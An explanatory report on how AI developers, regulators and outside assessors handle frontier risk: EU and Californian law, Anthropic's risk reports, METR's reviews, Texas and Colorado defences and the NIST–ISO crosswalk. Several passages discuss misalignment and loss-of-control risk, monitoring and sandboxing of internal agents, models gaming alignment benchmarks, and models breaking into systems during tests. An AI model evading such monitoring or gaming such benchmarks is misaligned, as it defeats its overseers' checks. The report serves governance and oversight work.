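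A signatory produces two main documents. The framework describes its general process, including the tiers. The Model Report shows how the signatory applied that process to one model, and includes the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. According to the law firm BCLP, the signatory must send the Model Report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and must repeat its risk assessment at least every 12 months.

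METR's template, which anyone may copy, has headings for nearly everything in a framework, from risk identification to monitoring after release. A company could fill in most of it in a week. The tiers are difficult to fill in because no template can supply evidence that a tier is in the right place.

Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public sees less than the AI Office does. A regulator may hold a detailed report on the refund agent's model that neither the vendor nor the shop can read.

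### Who signed, and who can enforce it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to it.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Hill explains that the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

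A developer that keeps a model inside the company may still have obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

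Developers file reports with the AI Office, but it doesn't approve models before release. A vendor is therefore wrong to describe its supplier's model as "approved under the EU Code of Practice".

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before convening a working group on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

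The law concerns catastrophic risks, which Brookings, a think tank, summarises as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework and review it every year. The law also requires a transparency report with each new model, reports of serious safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must deal with catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

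*SB 53* also requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a mapping. According to the bill's own summary, developers need only describe their approach, although Brookings writes that frameworks must "show alignment" with standards. A developer could write that it takes account of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 without linking any of its tests to a numbered requirement.

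California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty gives commitments some force, but it also encourages developers to keep them vague, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. The law partly offsets this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

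### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the plan, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon in the EU's list (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability and also covers safeguards, model weight security and incident response.

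Anthropic intends the framework to meet "other regulatory requirements" as well as SB 53. Anthropic's description of it doesn't mention harmful manipulation, the remaining risk in the EU Code, so readers may want to check the framework's text before citing it for that risk.

The company also has an older Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. Anthropic calls this its voluntary safety policy and says it may go beyond the law or differ from it. Readers need to know which document a promise comes from, because California can fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework but not the voluntary policy.

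Some critics think this split lets the company keep its firmer promises out of the enforceable document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says the compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also objects that the third version of the voluntary policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when Anthropic can't show that the risk is under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

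If Calvin is right about internal deployment, the compliance framework might still satisfy SB 53, because a developer can describe how it handles internal use without promising any particular limit. That would be a weakness in both the law and the framework.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. Google uses "critical capability levels", which it defines separately for each kind of risk. The companies set these thresholds independently, so a buyer can't conclude that a model below OpenAI's "High" is safer than one that has reached a given tier at Anthropic or Google.

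### One risk, from the law to the published result

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 assesses misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate threat model for cyber offence, even though Anthropic disclosed around the same time that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Readers have to look for that risk in the system cards, which Anthropic publishes with each new model.

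The concern about automated AI research is that it could speed up AI development so much that people can't keep their safeguards up to date, which would make a loss of control more likely. Loss of control is one of the EU Code's four risks. SB 53's provision on internal use is also relevant, because this research takes place inside the company.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to the company's voluntary policy since the previous report. Anthropic disclosed the change openly, but a threshold that moves between reports offers less protection than tiers fixed in advance, as the EU Code envisages.

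A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on other signs, such as how fast its models are improving overall.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading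 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but it left out the two things a reader most needed to know, which were how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 matters little in practice, but a threshold turns it into a yes or a no, and the company that made the estimate also faced the consequences of the result.

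In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's report also describes safeguards for models used inside the company: automated monitoring, sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions. The report lists them under misalignment, but they would also apply to agents doing research.

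| Link | What the public can read | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | The EU Code and SB 53 | Nothing |
| Threshold | The voluntary policy, and the fact that the threshold changed | How the company treats a borderline result |
| Evaluation | That the main task-based tests have saturated | Much of the internal data used instead |
| Safeguards | A description of the monitoring and blocking | How well they work from day to day |
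| Result | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | The full private estimate, which METR has described in part |
| Outside review | METR's conclusions | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports with very different levels of access. For METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

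The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

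The most important thing for a customer to know about METR's agreement with the "low" rating is that it rests on limited capabilities. That reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic releases several a year, so reassurance based on good safeguards would last longer.

In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

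On 5 November, METR published the first large assessment based on high access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

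METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

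METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress has doubled, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. Progress can therefore have doubled without AI alone having doubled it, so a threshold has to specify whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part caused by AI.

Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

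OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Limits on what they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
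| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and staff, for eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The lightest review had no redactions and the deepest had many. Reviewers who see more confidential information have more to leave out, so publication without redactions is a poor measure of an assessment's quality.

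Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its people are too close to those they assess. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

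The last point is the strongest, and it undermines the comparison with bank examiners, who have legal authority. But the essay, which predates the autumn reviews, underrates METR's ability to embarrass Anthropic by publishing, even though METR can't stop a release. METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. An assessor that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have published either finding.

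Comparisons between companies would also help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might operate without their developers' control. METR reported that, apart from the cases it flags, no company had redacted information important to METR's conclusions.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

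Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, took a different approach and scored the frameworks. They assessed twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score that a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

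| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The companies' weakest areas included those that matter most when they write their own thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", even about pausing development, and several judged their own risk relative to what competitors were doing. If every company does that, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

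The criteria behind these percentages build on an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so the companies lost marks for departing from a model they had never agreed to follow. The study scored only whether a commitment appeared in the text, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company that writes little down would do badly.

The study dates from December 2025. Anthropic has since published its compliance framework and rewritten its voluntary policy, so the 34% figure is out of date for Anthropic. The finding about vague language is probably less dated, given what happened with the factor of 2.

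### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The best reason to let developers set their own thresholds is that nobody knows enough to write good ones into law. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If a legislature had required Anthropic's task-based tests for automated research in 2024, developers would now have to run tests that no longer show anything useful.

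Models also differ, so a threshold for a model that writes and runs code would make little sense for one that only generates video. And when one company commits to something specific, regulators can see that it is feasible. Stelling and colleagues make this point in favour of comparing frameworks, and they quantify it with their peer ceiling.

However, a developer that sets its own test has a strong incentive to choose one it will pass. It usually knows roughly how its next model will perform when it drafts the threshold, and billions of dollars may depend on the release. Setting the tiers in advance helps only if they don't change later, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

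The scores also suggest that immature science explains weak risk analysis fairly well, since even the best practices combined reach only 39%. It doesn't explain weak governance, where the best practices combined reach 75% but the median score is 20%. A company can appoint an executive responsible for risk without a breakthrough in measurement, yet the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal audit.

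So a sensible law would leave the thresholds to developers for now but be much stricter about how they are managed, requiring a named person in charge, a public record of every change, and outside assessors with a legal right of access. Anthropic accepts part of this. Its June 2026 policy paper proposed that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). A legal right of access would also answer Gyges's complaint that the company can dismiss its examiners.

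Cotra argues that companies' current claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. That would also show which investigators are good. METR's November assessment fell well short of this because of the redactions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stresses in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, and an outside team can't repeat a test if the key inputs are secret.

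### What the refund agent's vendor can cite

The vendor could attach its supplier's framework and risk report to its own mapping, but these documents would support very few rows because they assess the model, not the refund agent built on it.

*Article 53* of the AI Act is more useful here because it requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation about their capabilities and limits. The vendor should ask for that documentation, look for anything on prompt injection or tool use, and cite it with the exact model version.

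If the vendor cites the risk report, it should include the scope of the verdict. An accurate questionnaire entry would limit the verdict to misalignment risk as of July 2026, give METR's main reason for agreeing, and state whether the refund agent runs on one of the models covered or on a newer one. An entry such as "Our model supplier's catastrophic risk is low, as METR has confirmed" omits these details.

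## State laws that reward following a framework: Texas and Colorado

A voluntary framework gains legal force when a statute protects companies that follow it. California's SB 53 only requires frontier developers to describe how they take account of standards. Texas and Colorado went further and wrote NIST's guidance into legal defences, which let a company avoid liability by proving certain facts, even if it broke the law. A mapping that a vendor wrote for a customer's questionnaire could then become evidence in a dispute with the state's attorney general.

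Only the Texas defence is in force. Colorado passed a stricter one in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it ever applied.

### What Texas prohibits

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars companies from building or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide. The section most relevant to the refund agent prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Protected characteristics include race, national origin and disability. A worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to show intent.

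Suppose the refund agent refuses honest claims more often when customers write poor English. Language isn't on the list, so the attorney general would have to connect it to something that is, such as national origin. The attorney general would also need to show that the refusals broke an existing discrimination law and that the vendor or shop intended to discriminate, so accidental bias probably doesn't violate HB 149.

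Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and must notify the company at least 60 days before suing. The company can prevent the lawsuit by curing the violation within that time and sending a written statement that confirms the cure and any necessary changes to its internal policies, with documents showing how it cured the violation. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

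### Four ways to discover a violation

It would be easy to assume that HB 149 protects any company that follows NIST's generative AI profile, but the text is narrower. Under section 552.105(e), a court may not find a company liable if the company discovers a violation in one of four ways. The profile matters for only one of them:

| How the company discovers the violation | Does it need a framework? | Records that would prove it |
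|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred | No | The dated complaint, and the ticket that links it to the finding |
| Testing, including red-teaming | No | The scope, the full results and the date when someone recognised the problem |
| Following a state agency's guidelines | No, only the guidelines | The version of the guidelines, and the step that exposed the problem |
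| An internal review | Yes, "substantially complies" with NIST's profile or another recognised framework | Minutes of the review, plus a mapping with evidence |

The fourth route is the hardest to prove because the Texas Legislature did not define substantial compliance, and the profile contains more than 200 suggested actions with no pass mark. A company would need to record which actions it adopted for each release and why it left out the others.

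The company must also follow the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what the Texas defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. If the White House's instructions led NIST to drop harmful bias from a future profile, a company might comply with that profile without testing for discrimination, then rely on that compliance in a discrimination case. A company should keep a dated copy of the profile with its mapping to prove which version it followed.

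Another "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI is also acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 very likely qualifies, and a certificate would be good evidence if its scope included the refund agent. AIUC-1 is less certain to qualify because it is very new and one company wrote it. OWASP's Top 10 lists probably don't qualify, since they only catalogue threats.

The testing route requires none of this. For a vendor that already red-teams its agent, a complete test report is probably more useful in Texas than a long table of NIST codes.

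A separate provision protects a company when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. If the shop rewrote the agent's prompt to reject customers with foreign names, the vendor would want a log showing who changed it and when.

The testing defence doesn't require a company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation by red-teaming and did nothing. A court might reject that reading, because it would make the 60-day cure period pointless for any company that tests.

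The defence is also puzzling because a company would normally know, without a test, whether it intended to discriminate. It makes more sense if an employee secretly set the agent to reject certain customers and the red team caught it.

### Colorado's stricter defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and lending. A decision about an ordinary refund would not have counted. But if the vendor extended the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, that would probably have counted as a lending service. The act also covered unintended discrimination and named limited proficiency in English as a protected characteristic.

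A company that used a high-risk system had to run a risk management programme. To judge whether the programme was reasonable, the state would compare it with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, among other factors. Companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from this duty if they met certain conditions.

Frameworks also formed part of a defence, for which a company had to prove three things:

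- **It found the violation itself**, through feedback that it had encouraged, through red-teaming as NIST uses the term, or through an internal review. The records would be much the same as in Texas.
- **It cured the violation.** This would take the change to the system and a retest showing that the discrimination had stopped.
- **It otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001**, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated. A certificate would help with ISO/IEC 42001, but the company would need its own mapping for NIST's framework.

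The last condition would have been expensive for a small company. The shop with 12 employees might be exempt from running a risk programme and still be unable to use the defence. The defence also applied only to actions brought by the attorney general, so it would not have helped in a customer's discrimination lawsuit under another law.

However, the act removed two reasons to avoid testing. Using a system solely to test it for discrimination did not count as discrimination, and a company could give the attorney general its risk policy or impact assessment without waiving legal privilege over the contents.

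No court ever applied the defence. The legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, and Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May.

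### What the 2026 replacement kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It does not mention NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or red-teaming, and it drops the earlier act's risk programme, impact assessments and framework defence. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026), Davis Wright Tremaine warned that x.AI's lawsuit could still delay the new law.

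The legislature kept several duties to inform people. A developer must tell the companies that use its system about known limitations and risks. Those companies must notify consumers. After an adverse decision, they must also offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review.

| | Texas HB 149 | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Repealed before it applied | Applies from January 2027 |
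| Unintended discrimination | Not enough by itself | Prohibited | Left to other laws |
| Role of frameworks | A condition for the internal review route | Part of the risk programme and the defence | None |
| Role of red-teaming | A way to discover a violation | A way to discover a violation, followed by a cure | None |
| Chance to cure | 60 days after notice | Part of the defence | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations |

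Complying with the 2026 act is not a defence under any other law. Mapping controls to NIST's framework can still help a company find the risks it has to disclose, but the company no longer gets special treatment for doing so.

The rules are still in draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Weiser's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" but hasn't defined them or bound itself to the promise. The Chamber wants the promise written into the rules, and the rules aligned more closely with companies' existing compliance regimes. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

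### A partial fix for discriminatory refusals

Suppose the vendor's red team submits 500 valid refund claims, half in fluent English and half in broken English. The agent refuses 10 of the fluent claims (4%) and 45 of those in broken English (18%). The vendor records the result, changes the system prompt and tests again. The agent now refuses 24 of the claims in broken English (9.6%) and still refuses 4% of the fluent ones. The vendor ships the new version and schedules more work for March.

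| Record | How it helps the vendor | How it hurts the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| First test report | The vendor looked for discrimination and found it without outside pressure | The vendor knew about the gap from that date |
| Change log | It acted on the finding | It changed only the prompt |
| Retest | The fix almost halved the refusals | The vendor knew that the gap remained when it shipped |
| Approval to ship | It may show temporary protection, such as staff review of every refusal | It may show that the vendor put sales first |

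In Texas, the first report is good evidence that the vendor did not intend to discriminate, since a company that wanted these refusals would have little reason to measure them. The retest is riskier for the vendor because the attorney general could argue that continuing to sell the agent meant accepting the discrimination, even though knowing about an unequal result isn't the same as wanting it. The vendor's best answer would be a plan to fix the problem by a set date, with staff review until then.

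If a court found a violation, the vendor could claim the defence by arguing that it discovered the problem through red-teaming. It should not tell the attorney general that it has cured the violation, because the retest contradicts that claim and breaching the statement carries its own penalty.

Under Colorado's 2024 act, the vendor would have lost the defence because the same records about instalment decisions showed that it had discovered the violation but hadn't cured it. The defence required a cure even if the vendor complied with NIST's framework. If its testing showed that the deployed agent had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, the vendor would also have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

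Under the 2026 act, the vendor would have to disclose the remaining gap to the shop as a known risk. If a customer sued under Colorado's discrimination laws, the court would divide fault between the vendor and the shop. A vendor that had shared the retest would be in a much better position than one that had kept it secret. The act voids contract clauses that make the shop pay for the vendor's own discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

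Some companies may be tempted to destroy the report or never write one, because the Texas attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics and known limitations after a consumer complains through the state's online form. Without records, a vendor would have nothing damaging to hand over, but it also couldn't prove that it had discovered anything. Having lawyers commission the test may keep the report confidential, though the vendor will generally have to give up that protection to use the report in its defence.

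### Do these defences reward testing or paperwork?

The argument for these defences is that a test can create evidence against the company that runs it. If the law punishes only what a company knows, its safest course is not to test, and a defence gives it a reason to do so. The Cloud Security Alliance supported Colorado's original defence because it gave companies a clear route to compliance and held them accountable for bias in their systems.

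The opposing argument is that companies will produce whatever documents the defence requires. SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* quotes advice to align with NIST's framework and "be ready to show regulators you've done your due diligence". The advice is sensible, but a company could follow it by assembling a folder of policies without trying to measure refusals. Dhiman describes a similar complaint from critics of the EU AI Act, who say it relies too much on correct procedure and too little on continuing assessment of actual risk.

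Colorado's 2024 defence answered the paperwork objection better than the Texas one because it required companies to cure the violation. But it also required them to comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative, which would have favoured companies with large compliance departments. A better law would protect any company that finds a problem through its own testing, fixes it within a set time and shows that the fix passes a retest, whichever framework the company follows.

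The Texas defence may not encourage much testing. HB 149 bans discrimination only when it is intentional, so a company whose agent is accidentally biased already faces little risk of liability under the law. The defence is most useful to companies that face a serious risk, and there may be few of them.

By early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the Texas defence. The state had until 1 September to publish its complaint form. If it waited until then, the 60-day notice means that a case that began with a complaint could hardly have reached court before November.

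On 23 October the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws rather than HB 149, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Kite (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* that the suit alleges deceptive marketing about safety. The HB 149 defence applies only to actions under that Act, so it does not protect OpenAI in this suit. A vendor that falsely advertises its compliance with NIST's profile could face the same kind of claim.

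Enforcement also depends on who is attorney general. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, backed Paxton's Senate campaign. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the state's next attorney general has pledged more regulation and consumer protection. The first real test of the defence may therefore come in 2027.

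## The crosswalk from NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001

Colorado's repealed defence required most companies to comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor that already holds an ISO certificate might hope to meet the NIST requirement with little extra work by using a crosswalk, a published table that links the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST hosts one that lists all 72 subcategories of its framework, with the related clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001 beside each.

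NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the provider of the table and warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the ISO standard. Another crosswalk, for ISO's guide to AI risk management, was also made from a final draft. The page marks that one as superseded and lists a revised version from August 2025, but it lists no revision of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk.

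The crosswalk links every NIST subcategory to at least one part of ISO/IEC 42001 and includes all 38 controls in Annex A. (The controls have "B" numbers because Microsoft cites Annex B, which explains how to implement each one.) A vendor could truthfully write that it links 100% of the subcategories and controls. But the crosswalk omits clause 4.2, on the needs of interested parties, even though a company must meet that clause to get a certificate. Many of the links are also weak.

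### Strong rows and weak rows

For each row of the crosswalk, a vendor needs to know whether meeting one requirement also meets the other, and the answer can differ by direction. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in transport systems, uses a "strictness test" to check whether every implementation that satisfies one requirement also satisfies the other. If the test fails in both directions, the method keeps both requirements.

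Here is that question applied to three rows of the crosswalk:

| NIST subcategory | Linked ISO items | Does meeting ISO meet NIST? | Does meeting NIST meet ISO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4, monitoring the system in production | Clause 9.1 on monitoring, B.6.2.6 on operation and monitoring, B.6.2.8 on event logs | Almost always | Not fully, because ISO also covers event logs and the management system itself |
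| Govern 1.6, an inventory of AI systems | B.4.2 to B.4.6, on documenting data, tools, computing and human resources | No | No |
| Measure 2.7, evaluating security and resilience | Seven items, including roles, policies and objectives for responsible use | No | No |

The crosswalk's row for Measure 2.4 is a strong match. If the refund agent's vendor monitors the agent in operation and logs its tool calls, it can use the same records for both documents. There is a small gap, because a vendor with a live dashboard of refund totals but no event log could meet Measure 2.4 without meeting ISO's logging control.

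The match for Govern 1.6, which calls for an inventory of AI systems, is much weaker. Suppose the vendor has documented the refund agent's model, help pages, servers and staff, as ISO's resource controls require for that system. If its personnel department also uses an AI tool to sort job applications and nobody has listed it, the inventory NIST asks for is incomplete. The ISO auditor may never notice, because the vendor left recruitment outside the scope of its certificate. A spreadsheet naming both systems would complete the inventory without documenting their data or tools.

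The row for Measure 2.7 is the biggest problem for red-teaming. It has no link to B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, although the crosswalk links that item to 12 other subcategories, including Measure 2.6 on safety. A vendor that has filed its prompt injection tests under Measure 2.7 and follows the crosswalk will find items on policies and job roles, but none on testing. The vendor should add a link to the corresponding control, A.6.2.4, and note that Microsoft's crosswalk doesn't contain it.

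Some rows also contain plain mistakes. The row for Map 1.4 cites "B.2.2 Customers", but B.2.2 is the AI policy and the control on customers is B.10.4, so a reader can't tell which one Microsoft meant. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different links. ISO charges for the standard, which makes errors in the ISO references harder for a small company to catch.

### Five ways that requirements can relate

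A link alone can't show the difference between Measure 2.4 and Govern 1.6. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for recording that kind of difference. The document was written for cybersecurity and privacy, but its method doesn't depend on those subjects.

Scarfone and colleagues define a crosswalk as a mapping that records only that two items are related. They think it works for pointing people to further reading, or for a first draft by a team with little time. Users still have to read both documents to find out how the items are related.

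For a closer comparison, they borrow five relationships from set theory, including the "subset" and "intersects" labels that the Secure Controls Framework uses. Each requirement is treated as the set of things it demands. The examples here are invented:

| A compared with B | Requirement A | Requirement B | What a vendor that meets A has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Staff approve every refund above $100 | No refund above $100 without staff approval | Met B |
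| Subset of | Log every refund | Log every tool call | Met part of B |
| Superset of | Log every tool call | Log every refund | Met B |
| Intersects with | List every AI system and its owner | Record each system's owner, data and tools | Met part of B |
| No relationship | Cap refunds at $100 | Measure the agent's energy use | Nothing towards B |

The mapper also has to give a rationale, which means choosing whether to compare the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out each requirement. This choice can change which relationship the mapper records. Scarfone and colleagues describe two NIST requirements on managing credentials that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if the two documents use those words for the same people. If a table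 gives the relationship without the rationale, the reader can't tell which kind of comparison the mapper made.

By these definitions, Measure 2.4 is roughly a subset of the ISO items beside it, and Govern 1.6 at best intersects with the items beside it. *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), the Secure Controls Framework's similar table for NIST's main framework, gives Govern 1.6 only an "intersects with" link, at strength 5 out of 10, even to a control that requires an inventory of AI systems. The rating seems reasonable because NIST also wants the inventory to have resources that match the organisation's risk priorities, and the control doesn't mention resources.

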